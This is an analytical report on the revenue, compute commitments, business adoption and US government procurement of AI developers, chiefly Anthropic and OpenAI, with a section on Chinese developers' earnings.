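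That comparison is probably unfair to Anthropic. When Microsoft sold OpenAI's models, it ran them on its own chips, so OpenAI's 20% share was close to a licence fee, with few costs to cover. Anthropic pays for the compute behind Claude even when the customer buys it from a cloud company, and most of the price has to cover that cost. A fairer adjustment would subtract only the cloud company's fee for making the sale. If that fee were 20%, Anthropic's run rate in July would have been at least $52 billion, still well ahead of OpenAI's, even if every sale had gone through a cloud company.

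Since April 2026 OpenAI has received no share of Microsoft's sales, which makes the comparison harder. If a company spends $100 on GPT models through Microsoft, OpenAI now records nothing, but it records $100 if the same company buys from OpenAI directly. OpenAI's own revenue is also harder to compare over time, because the 2025 figures include a share of Microsoft's sales and the figures since April don't. OpenAI therefore grew slightly faster over the past year than the reported tripling, at least in terms of use.

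Gross revenue is the better measure of how much customers pay for a developer's models, and net revenue is closer to what the developer can spend. A comparison of reach would ideally add all of Microsoft's sales of GPT models to OpenAI's total, but Microsoft doesn't publish that figure.

### What Chinese developers earn

Two research groups estimate that the combined revenue of the leading Chinese developers is about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* covers seven companies, and Epoch AI covers six. The table shows their estimates in billions of dollars a year, as 凤凰网, China Money Network and 张 report them. The Rhodium figures date from March to August 2026.

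| Developer | Rhodium Group | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Alibaba | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Z.ai | 1.6–1.8 | 1.8 |
| Moonshot | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MiniMax | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Kuaishou | only in the total | – |
| Total | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| OpenAI | 40 | 40 |
| Anthropic | 65 | 65 |

Both groups probably relied on the same company statements and press reports, since so many of their figures are identical, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figures are accurate. The exception is DeepSeek, for which their revenue figures differ by a factor of two. Rhodium calculates that investors value DeepSeek at 163 times its annual revenue. Epoch's figure would lower the multiple to about 74, still higher than for any other developer in the table with a known valuation.

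The totals are also incomplete. The numbers for ByteDance and Alibaba, the two largest companies on the list, mainly cover the sale of access to models, according to 张, so they miss whatever AI adds to the companies' advertising, shopping and other cloud services. The same problem applies to Google.

Part of the gap reflects prices. If Chinese developers charged a fifth as much as American ones for the same work, their $11 billion would pay for as much work as $55 billion at American prices. They would then be doing about half as much paid work as OpenAI and Anthropic, despite earning only a tenth as much. The one-fifth ratio is hypothetical, but even consumer subscriptions are much cheaper in China. MiniMax charges about 55 yuan ($8) a month for a standard plan for its video generator, and Z.ai charges about 79 yuan ($12) for a chatbot subscription, while ChatGPT Plus starts at $20.

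Most users pay nothing. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax's apps averaged 27.6 million monthly users, of whom 1.77 million, or about 6%, paid. That is slightly more than ChatGPT's 5%, so Chinese consumers don't seem unusually reluctant to pay. After direct costs, MiniMax kept only 4.7% of its revenue from these apps, compared with 69.4% of its revenue from business services. The app margin is low because each paying user brings in little revenue and free users are expensive to serve.

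Open weights probably explain more of the gap than free use does, because they affect the business customers who pay most. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek receives only 8% of what customers spend on its models. If so, and if DeepSeek earns between $0.5 billion and $1 billion a year, customers spend roughly $6 billion to $12.5 billion a year on its models. The upper figure exceeds the combined revenue of all six companies, so it may well be too high. Even so, DeepSeek's revenue greatly understates how much people use its models.

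The low revenue may still hurt these companies, because most of them also have thin margins. Rhodium estimates the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, at 45% for DeepSeek, 26% for Z.ai and 18% for MiniMax, compared with about 65% for Anthropic. DeepSeek looks like a partial exception. Epoch thinks it keeps 70% to 80% of the revenue from its V4 models when it sells them through its own API, so its low prices there seem to reflect low costs.

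Z.ai's revenue run rate rose from $74 million in January 2026 to $1.6 billion in August, even though it publishes the weights of its models. Its business also shifted away from installing models on the premises of customers such as banks and government bodies. These installations fell from 73.7% of revenue in 2025 to 13.5% in the first half of 2026. They had a margin of nearly 49% but were hard to expand because each one needed its own staff to deliver and maintain it. API sales can grow much faster, but at about half the margin.

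Revenue is also a poor guide to how much compute these companies will have, because investors and the state pay for much of it. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, roughly six times their combined annual revenue. State funds and related institutions supply about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI this year, and 47% of direct investment in chips and servers. Rhodium expects China to invest $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, about 17% of the $800 billion Rhodium estimates for American data centres. China's share of investment is therefore well above its developers' share of revenue.

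That spending has turned a combined surplus at Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu into a shortfall. After investment, they had 170 billion yuan left over in the first half of 2025 but were short by 16 billion yuan a year later. They can keep spending for some time by borrowing and issuing shares, but it has not yet brought in enough revenue to justify it.

### What Anthropic has promised to buy

A compute commitment is a signed obligation to buy or lease capacity in future years. Anthropic's filing of 10 November lists $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and related infrastructure. This is about 11 times its October run rate, but the payments are spread over almost two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the payment schedule.

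| Period | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic has signed fewer contracts that run past 2030, so the drop after that year doesn't mean it expects to need less compute. Half of the headline total is therefore little help in estimating the company's size over the next few years, when competition with OpenAI and Google is likely to matter most.

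When the first version of the S-1 came out in October, the table of contractual obligations was blank. Journalists had to add up the contracts from descriptions elsewhere in the document, and they reached very different totals.

- Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases and up to $750 billion with leases of computing chips.
- Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, added $417 billion for deals starting in 2026 and 2027 to between $125 billion and $150 billion for capacity that starts later, which gives $542 billion to $567 billion.
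- Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reached $630 billion from seven contracts for infrastructure services and equipment leases.
- Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion.

The totals differ mostly because of leases. Some totals cover only cloud services, while others add chips that Anthropic will lease and run in buildings that partners manage for it. Several contracts also give a range or a maximum instead of a fixed amount, so the total depends on which figure one uses. New deals changed the total further, as Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the first filing and the amended one. The amended filing put the overall total at $895.4 billion.

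### Firm and cancellable commitments

Tully found that $441 billion of the $630 billion, or 70%, was non-cancellable, so Anthropic has to pay it even if it leaves the chips idle. Anthropic expects to spend the remaining $189 billion but could avoid doing so under some conditions.

The agreement with SpaceX is the clearest case. InterCapital takes the terms from SpaceX's own filing of May 2026. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, up to $45 billion in all, for capacity at the Colossus data centres. Either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice. At any moment Anthropic is therefore certain to owe only about three more payments:

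3 × $1.25 billion = $3.75 billion

That is 8% of the $45 billion. Anthropic has since signed further deals with SpaceX, and Forlini puts the maximum at $120.5 billion through 2029. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the S-1 describes a 90-day notice period for the SpaceX contracts. If that period applies to all of them and the payments are spread evenly over about three years, only around $10 billion is committed at any given time.

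The press totals don't include this adjustment. Kahn gives at least $389.9 billion for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, while Rijo gives at least $269 billion for the first three. The difference is almost exactly the SpaceX deals' full value of $120.5 billion, so Kahn's total counts them in full.

SpaceX can also give notice. It develops its own Grok models and could decide that it needs the chips itself. Anthropic would then have three months to replace a large part of its Nvidia capacity. A contract that the supplier can't cancel is worth much more to a developer than one at the same price that it can.

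Even firm commitments are a poor basis for ranking developers. Suppose two companies each use $50 billion of compute a year, but one signs contracts for two years and the other for ten. The first has $100 billion in commitments and the second has $500 billion, although they have the same capacity. The amount due in the next 12 months is a much better indicator of capacity because a longer contract doesn't increase it.

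### What the two companies spend now

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023. It spent about $3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $5.6 billion in the second. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the third quarter at nearly $10 billion, an annual rate of close to $40 billion.

$40 billion would rent about 4 million H100e at the roughly $1.15 per H100e-hour that Anthropic seems to have paid early in the year. That is more than three times what it used at the end of 2025. The actual number is probably lower, because the average price Anthropic pays has gone up. In the third quarter, it spent $5.0 billion, about half of its compute spending, on compute under short-term commitments, which it says "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts.

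OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. If Anthropic spends $12 billion in the last quarter, its total for the year will be about $31 billion, or 62% of OpenAI's, up from 42% in 2025. OpenAI still buys far more compute over the year, even though it reports less revenue than Anthropic.

There is no public schedule of OpenAI's commitments to compare with Anthropic's $900.9 billion. Figures for OpenAI taken from press releases would mix firm orders, options and statements of intent, as the October totals for Anthropic did.

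The ratio of revenue to compute spending shows how much of a developer's growth its customers are paying for. Tully reports that Anthropic earned less than 70 cents in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The third-quarter figure works out to about $1.70. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. It blames the change mainly on expensive short-term compute and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

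### Capacity and dependence

Compute is scarce, so a signed contract for it is valuable. It gives a developer capacity that its rivals can't have, usually at a lower price than it would pay later. A company that reserves too little may have to pay high prices to meet demand, as Anthropic did in its third quarter.

Reserving too much capacity could be worse. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring. EconoTimes reports that he plans around a slow-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which Anthropic expects to exceed about nine times out of ten. He said this before the company signed most of its current deals, so it's unclear how cautious the plan still is.

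Anthropic's compute commitments average $117 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030, which gives some idea of the revenue it is counting on. If compute took 48% of revenue, as it did in the second quarter of 2026, the company would need about $244 billion of revenue a year, three times its October run rate. Tripling revenue would be modest growth by its recent standards, but its growth has slowed from 144% between the first and second quarters to 47% between the second and third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to stronger competition from OpenAI and to customers' complaints about some of Anthropic's models.

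Anthropic's customers have promised it very little in return. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of signed sales still to deliver, according to Kahn. The company is trying to move large customers to multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum, in exchange for cheaper tokens. Until more of them accept, a fall in demand would leave Anthropic with most of its compute bill and much less money to pay it. In Beckley's terms, compute obligations are costs. They raise a developer's gross resources but reduce its net resources in a bad year.

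Anthropic held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before it sold shares to the public. That was almost twice its commitments for the next 12 months. A smaller company with the same contracts would be at much greater risk.

Anthropic's suppliers are another source of risk. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell it compute, but they also own stakes in it, use its models, resell them to others and develop competing ones. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things from its orders that help them compete. Google perhaps has the strongest reason to put its own needs first, because it can't use the chips it rents to Anthropic for Gemini.

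Suppliers also finance much of what Anthropic buys from them. Forlini lists up to $42 billion of potential financing from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. In one arrangement, a separate company borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies those chips, guarantees $29 billion of the debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Amazon has a credit facility for Anthropic that becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers compute.

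This makes the suppliers dependent on Anthropic too. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would have to cover the guaranteed debt, and Amazon and Google would lose on their shares as well as their contracts. The suppliers therefore have a strong reason to keep Anthropic running, though they would also have a strong bargaining position if it got into trouble.

Amazon's and Google's shares don't give them much say in how Anthropic is run, though either company could put pressure on Anthropic by withholding chips. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of stock without voting rights, held mainly by "strategic business partners". The founders control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a special share, and a trust with no financial interest in the company can elect most of the board.

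Anthropic has two ways to reduce that pressure. It has written software that moves work between Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, which makes it easier to replace one supplier with another. It has also started a programme, Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips for data centres that partners set up and manage. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. These sites should make Anthropic less dependent on cloud companies that compete with it, but they also add to the bills it has to pay even if customers leave.

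## Payment data and surveys: adoption by businesses

A developer could earn $10 billion from five customers or from five million. Penetration, the share of a defined group of organisations that use or pay for a developer's products, distinguishes these cases. In the United States, the main sources of penetration data are the payments company Ramp, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures and the Census Bureau.

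### Ramp's payment records

Ramp provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, so it can see what they buy. Its AI Index covers more than 85,000 American firms. Ramp counts a firm as a developer's customer if it made any payment for the developer's products that month, which it works out from merchant names and the individual lines on receipts and invoices. Then

penetration = firms that paid the developer ÷ all firms in the sample

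A single $20 subscription makes a firm a customer, just as a $2 million bill does.

*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026), reported that 44.8% of the firms paid Anthropic in October 2026 and 40.6% paid OpenAI. SpaceXAI reached 6.3%, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. In September, 0.3% paid DeepSeek and 0.2% paid the French developer Mistral.

In October, 56.8% of the firms paid for AI. The shares for Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of the firms paid both, which is half of those that paid for any AI. *Anthropic's breakout month* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that the overlap was 16% in January and 8% a year before that. Many firms add a second developer without dropping the first, so one developer's penetration can rise without the other's falling.

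The table shows how the two have changed over a year. All the figures are Ramp's, though some are taken from Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) and Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026). The October 2025 figures come from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*.

| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI | Any AI |
|---|---|---|---|
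| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% | 44.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% | 46.8% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% | – |
| May 2026 | 41% | 39% | – |
| September 2026 | 43.8% | 40.6% | 55.9% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | 56.8% |

Both developers appear to gain almost seven points between April and May, which is suspicious because OpenAI had been flat or falling for months. The likely cause is a change in how Ramp tracks individual vendors, which it announced in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*. Anthropic's rise is far too large for this change to explain, and most of it came earlier. But OpenAI's penetration may not have risen at all over the year.

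### Who is in the sample

Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms. Ramp describes them as growing faster than average and "tech-forward", though software start-ups make up less than 10% of them. They are also larger than most firms. In September, 65.7% of the large firms in the index paid for AI, against 62.5% of the medium-sized ones and 50.0% of the small ones. The overall figure was 55.9%, which implies that small firms make up between 53% and 62% of the sample. Nationally, nearly all firms are small, so correcting for size alone would lower the estimate to about 50%. Correcting for an interest in technology would presumably lower it further, but nobody has the data to do that.

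The St. Louis Fed data blog post *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that "more than half of all businesses" were paying for AI in September, but the figure applies only to businesses that use Ramp.

The sample has also grown quickly, from about 30,000 firms in the first edition of the index in 2025. If the newer customers differ from the older ones, some of the trend comes from the change in which firms are sampled.

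Ramp lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as partners for its data. That gives it some reason to stay on good terms with all three, but no obvious reason to favour one. It has also been fairly cautious about its results. When Anthropic first moved ahead, Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* warned readers not to treat Anthropic as the definitive leader.

### Tools that payments miss

Payment records can't show employees' use of free tools or personal accounts. They also miss AI that comes inside other software, as the St. Louis Fed points out. For example, a company that already pays for Google's office programs may get Gemini with them without a separate bill.

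Payment data must be missing most of Google's business users, because surveys show much higher adoption than Ramp's data. In January 2026 only 4.5% of Ramp's firms paid Google for AI. Two months later, an Enterprise Technology Research survey of about 500 respondents found that 40% of enterprises used Gemini and planned to keep using it, compared with 56% for OpenAI and 48% for Claude, according to SaaStr's *Who's winning enterprise AI now?*. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) puts Google first, with 68% of enterprises using "Google Cloud or Gemini" in production in September and 41% using OpenAI, but that category is too broad to measure Gemini because it seems to include firms that run Claude on Google's cloud.

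Ramp's data can also miss businesses that use OpenAI's models through Microsoft. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) surveyed 3,003 American business decision-makers in July and found that Microsoft Copilot had the widest adoption among large enterprises. Copilot relies heavily on OpenAI's models, but the customer pays Microsoft. An insurer whose 10,000 employees use GPT through Copilot would therefore not normally appear in Ramp's data as an OpenAI customer. If such firms are common, more businesses use OpenAI's models than Anthropic's, even though fewer pay OpenAI directly.

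### Menlo's survey of decision-makers

Menlo Ventures instead measures each developer's share of companies' spending. For Menlo's latest report, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 American decision-makers between 8 and 26 September 2026, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026). *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (观察者网, 2026) reports that they controlled more than $4 billion of AI spending.

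Menlo Ventures (2026) reports that Anthropic receives 55% of what enterprises spend on model APIs, up from 40% a year earlier. OpenAI's share rose from 27% to 31%, and Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Menlo Ventures (2025) put Anthropic at 32%, OpenAI at 25% and Google at 20% in mid-2025, but those figures measure production use rather than spending, so they aren't comparable with the later ones.

Open-weight models accounted for 19% of tokens and 4% of spending. Chinese developers' models made up 89% of open-weight spending, and Moonshot's Kimi alone made up 61%, or about 2.4% of all spending. Some of the money spent on Kimi went to the American companies that host it.

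Four hundred people is a small sample for estimating spending. They spend an average of $10 million each, but the amounts surely vary enormously. If one respondent with a budget of $200 million moved it all from OpenAI to Anthropic, Anthropic's share of the sample's spending would rise by five points. The sample's combined $4 billion is only about 2% of the $177 billion that Menlo estimates enterprises spend on AI worldwide, so that estimate must depend on much more than the survey.

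Menlo found that Anthropic was ahead, but it is also an investor in Anthropic, so other evidence is worth checking. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* notes that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has invested in OpenAI. a16z surveyed 100 executives at very large companies around the turn of 2026, and its *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* reported that OpenAI received about 56% of those companies' spending on models.

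The two surveys could both be roughly right. Menlo's market-share figures cover APIs, where coding agents are the main source of demand and Anthropic is strong, while a16z sampled only corporations with at least $500 million in annual revenue. a16z found that 78% of these companies used OpenAI in production and 44% used Anthropic. The data firm Yipit found similar rates, around 85% and 55%, in a panel of about 1,000 companies. Yipit's data supports a16z's adoption figures but doesn't show which developer received more money.

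Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check on Menlo's figures. 观察者网 reports that enterprises' use of open-weight models reached about 2.9 quadrillion tokens a month at an average of $0.13 per million, or about $377 million a month. If that is 4% of spending, the total is about $9.4 billion a month, or $113 billion a year, and Anthropic's 55% share is $62 billion. Anthropic's run rate in September was probably a little over $70 billion, and usage charges made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. At that share, usage charges would come to about $57 billion a year, reasonably close to the $62 billion implied by Menlo's figures.

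OpenAI's 31% would be $35 billion, which looks high for a company whose whole run rate, including ChatGPT subscriptions, was just over $40 billion in August. Menlo may be counting GPT models that Microsoft sells. The check doesn't suggest that Menlo has understated OpenAI's share, but it isn't fully independent, because Menlo could have used the accounts Anthropic published a week before Menlo's report.

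The next table puts the main results side by side.

| Source | Date | Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kharazian (Ramp) | January 2026 | firms that paid | 19.5% | 35.9% | 4.5% |
| Kharazian (Ramp) | October 2026 | firms that paid | 44.8% | 40.6% | – |
| a16z | turn of 2026 | firms using in production | 44% | 78% | – |
| SaaStr | March 2026 | firms using and planning to continue | 48% | 56% | 40% |
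| VentureBeat | September 2026 | firms using in production | – | 41% | 68%, with Google Cloud |
| Menlo Ventures | September 2026 | share of API spending | 55% | 31% | 9% |

### More customers, less money

A developer's share of spending depends on its penetration and on how much each customer pays:

spending on a developer = number of customers × average spending per customer

Suppose that 36 out of 100 firms each pay OpenAI $1,000 a month, for a total of $36,000. Fourteen firms pay Anthropic. Twelve of them also pay $1,000, but the other two are software companies that run agents all day and pay $30,000 each, so Anthropic receives $72,000. Anthropic therefore has twice OpenAI's revenue with fewer than half as many customers.

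Something like this happened in late 2025. Ramp had OpenAI ahead by 35.8% to 14.3% of firms, while Menlo had Anthropic ahead by 40% to 27% of API spending. If both sets of figures applied to the same group of firms, the average Anthropic customer was spending

(40 ÷ 14.3) ÷ (27 ÷ 35.8) ≈ 3.7

times as much as the average OpenAI customer. The latest figures give a ratio of about 1.6. Anthropic's newer customers may be more ordinary firms with smaller bills, although Ramp's change of method also affects the comparison.

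Spending differs between firms far more than in the example. In October 2026 the median firm that paid for AI spent $16.32 per employee, while the median among the top 1% was about $10,200, or 625 times as much. Kharazian says that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that most of these businesses are technology and finance companies backed by venture capital. A developer could therefore lose half its small customers with little effect on its revenue, whereas losing a few dozen of its largest would be financially disastrous but barely change its penetration.

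Ramp also tracks token spending among firms that use its tool for managing it. In the week ending 23 October, Anthropic received 60.5% of this spending, OpenAI 35.1% and Google 1.9%. The first two figures are close to Menlo's, but four weeks earlier they were 51.3% and 44.2%. Kharazian also reports that over October as a whole, token spending grew slightly faster for OpenAI (2.1%) than for Anthropic (0.5%), which is hard to reconcile with a nine-point swing to Anthropic. Ramp warns that these firms don't represent all its customers' AI spending. A single week's share could easily reflect one company's large project.

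### Official surveys

Unlike Ramp and Menlo, the Census Bureau draws its sample from businesses across the whole economy. It asks whether a business uses AI but not which developer's, so its results can't be used to rank developers.

The answers also depend heavily on the wording. In the first edition of its index, Ramp quoted the Bureau's question as "Does your business use artificial intelligence to produce goods and services?" It argued that this was too abstract, because respondents might not know whether to count a sales chatbot or an engineer who writes code with AI. Ramp found much higher adoption and concluded that the government was "vastly underreporting" it.

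The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. Ramp counts a dentist who pays for ChatGPT to write emails as an adopter, but the dentist could truthfully tell the Bureau that the practice doesn't use AI to produce its services. A bakery that designs its menus with a free chatbot might answer yes to the Bureau and never appear in Ramp's data. Because the two sources count different things and use different samples, a large gap would be likely even if every respondent understood the question.

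An official figure is still useful for scaling a private one. In October, about 79% of the Ramp firms that paid for AI paid Anthropic (44.8 ÷ 56.8). If an official survey found that 20% of all businesses paid for AI, multiplying the two would suggest that about 16% of all businesses paid Anthropic. That estimate would probably be too high, because it assumes that typical restaurants and builders choose the same developers as Ramp's customers. They may be more likely to use whatever AI comes with their existing software.

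### Anthropic's large customers

Anthropic's amended filing gives the best count of large accounts. Sacra reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the 12 months to 30 September 2026. Together they paid $26.1 billion, or about $2.2 million each, which was 74% of the company's revenue for the period. About 40 million smaller customers paid the rest, roughly $230 each. That is a little less than a year of the $20 monthly subscription, so most of them must be individuals.

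Revenue is concentrated even among the large customers. The five biggest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of about $1.7 billion each. Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue came from customers who were breaking its usage policy or commercial terms, so it may have to turn away some of this business.

The threshold has changed since the company's earlier announcements. Anthropic (2025) said that it had more than 300,000 business customers and defined a large account as one with over $100,000 in run-rate revenue. A firm that starts in September and spends $10,000 that month passes the run-rate test immediately, but under the new definition it must have actually spent $100,000. The newer count is therefore stricter, especially for a company with so many recent customers.

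The number of enterprise customers spending more than $1 million a year rose from 500 in February 2026 to over 1,000 by early April, according to Futurum Group. Sacra puts net revenue retention at about 900%, which means existing customers as a group are paying about nine times what they paid a year ago. Counting firms would not capture this increase.

OpenAI has published no comparable count of large accounts. The nearest figure for Google is that, by its own count, nearly 350 customers had each processed more than 100 billion tokens. Ramp's customers recently paid OpenAI and Anthropic an average of $0.56 per million tokens. At that price, 100 billion tokens would cost $56,000, and at twice that price, $112,000. Google's threshold is therefore probably not very different from Anthropic's in dollars, although Google's prices differ and its count may cover a different length of time. Anthropic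 has about 34 times as many customers above its threshold as Google has above its own. Though rough, this comparison suggests that Anthropic has many more heavy API customers, which fits the two companies' shares in Menlo's survey.

### Seats, use and changed work

Companies often buy AI as seats, meaning subscriptions for named employees, but the number of seats sold is a poor guide to how much people use them. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, according to Sacra. At the list price of $20 a month, those seats would cost about $113 million a year before any usage charges. A firm with 920 employees would spend the same amount if it matched the median AI spending per employee of Ramp's top 1%.

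Companies can use much less than they buy. In VentureBeat's September survey, 81% of enterprises running AI in production said that the graphics chips they used for it were idle at least half the time. Only 10% of enterprises had a figure for their return on AI infrastructure that their finance team had reviewed. These answers concern chips rather than seats, but they likewise show that companies can buy capacity without using much of it or knowing what it achieved.

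Businesses can also have a product without depending on it. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reported on a VentureBeat survey from August that measured both. Of 75 enterprises with OpenAI's agent-building tools, 52 used them as their main platform for coordinating agents, compared with 17 of the 45 that had Anthropic's. Among all 162 enterprises that named a main platform, 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. The groups are small, and a company can build agents on OpenAI's platform while sending much of the work to other models. But a customer that has built its agents around one platform would find it harder to leave, which gives the platform's developer more power than the same spending on tokens would.

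Changes in the work itself are the hardest to measure. The consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies about their AI investments and concluded that "the value didn't arrive", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Such surveys depend on managers' impressions, and some benefits may take years to appear.

In *Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026), Ramp's economists linked AI payments at more than 21,000 American firms to workforce records from the data company Revelio Labs, which let them measure employment without relying on managers' estimates. They found that firms adopting AI increased employment by 10%, including in entry-level jobs. AI may not have caused all of the increase, because a company that expects to grow will tend both to hire people and to buy new software. Headcount is also weak evidence of how employees' work has changed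 or which developer's model they use.

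## Procurement records: adoption by governments

Governments usually have to disclose much of what they buy, whereas businesses can keep their suppliers private. The United States publishes four kinds of record relevant to AI: government-wide purchase agreements, contract databases, security authorisations and inventories of how agencies use AI. An authorisation allows an agency to run a product, an agreement sets the price and a contract sets aside money, but all three can exist before any official has used the product. Only the inventories list uses, and they have large gaps.

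### The OneGov agreements

The General Services Administration (GSA) handles much of the federal government's buying. Through its OneGov programme, it negotiates one price with a supplier for all agencies. The first AI offers were nearly free. In August 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT for $1, according to Government Executive (2025), and GSA (2025) announced the same price for Claude. A month later, GSA (2025) offered Grok, the model from xAI (now SpaceXAI), at $0.42 per agency. GSA also made an arrangement for Meta's Llama models, whose weights were already public.

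GSA's *Buy SI*, a list of offers updated on 25 November 2026, still shows Grok at $0.42 per agency and Google's Gemini at $0.47. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", GSA's current term for AI.) If 56 agencies accepted Google's offer, Google would earn $26.32 whether they had a hundred Gemini users or a million, so spending under these agreements can't show how much agencies use the models.

OpenAI and Anthropic now charge the federal government by use. In September 2026, GSA announced a 50% discount on OpenAI's tokens, with no minimum order, and in October Anthropic agreed to a 40% discount. Payments to each company should now rise and fall with use, but at different rates, because $1 million buys tokens with a list price of $2 million from OpenAI and about $1.67 million from Anthropic. Google's flat prices last until February 2027 and xAI's until March, so federal spending can't be used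 to rank all four companies by use before then.

The official savings figures are also a poor guide to adoption. GSA credits its AI agreements with saving about $1.4 billion and expanding access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, or about $400 each. But the employee figure counts people who could use the tools, not those who do, and many agencies would never have bought them at full price. In Nextgov's *OneGov deals helping expand agencies’ AI adoption, GSA official says* (2026), a GSA official said the agreements had served mainly to "focus attention" on options for agencies to consider.

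Anthropic expects its new agreement to save the government $1 billion (*Expanding our partnership with GSA*, 2026). At a 40% discount, a buyer saves $2 for every $3 it pays, so Anthropic seems to expect about $1.5 billion in sales by January 2029. That is roughly $670 million a year, or less than 1% of its October run rate. This is a seller's forecast, but it suggests that even heavy government use would be a very small share of Anthropic's revenue.

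GSA may already have better data. OpenAI's agreement requires it to give GSA usage figures and has a checkpoint after one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026). If GSA published those figures and asked every supplier for the same ones, outsiders could for the first time compare how much different agencies use each developer's products.

### Contract ceilings and hidden suppliers

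A large contract can have several dollar values. The ceiling is the most the government may pay, the obligation is what it has legally committed so far, and the outlay is what it has paid. Federal databases such as USAspending distinguish these, but headlines usually give the ceiling because it is the biggest number and comes out first.

In July 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Government Executive described them as a $200 million contract with all four, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a two-year agreement with Anthropic alone for "up to $200 million". If the other three had the same ceiling, the combined ceiling would be $800 million.

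Even the correct ceiling is a poor estimate of spending. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic in March 2026, about eight months into the 24. Had it been spending the full amount at a steady rate, it would have paid

$200 million × 8 ÷ 24 ≈ $67 million

by then, and it may have paid far less.

Contract records also often list a reseller or partner instead of the AI developer. GSA directs agencies to resellers for Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. If an agency pays a reseller $1 million for Claude tokens, the contract record lists the reseller as the recipient. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. One partner was the data company Palantir, whose contracts cover much besides Claude. A search for "Anthropic" in a contract database would therefore miss much of the government's use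 of Claude.

### Security authorisations

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is the US government's standard security review for cloud services. GSA says cloud suppliers must have FedRAMP approval or be in the process of getting it. In June 2025, Claude received authorisation for FedRAMP High and for the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5, the highest certifications for unclassified work.

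These authorisations show which kinds of data an agency may put into a model, but not how widely the model is used. A service that one small office uses has the same certificate as one that a whole department uses every day. Agencies can also reach a model through a cloud company's authorised service, so the developer's name may again be missing.

### The inventories of AI uses

Each year, federal agencies report their AI uses to the White House Office of Management and Budget. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier. FedScoop puts the increase at nearly 70%, presumably because it uses a higher total for 2024.

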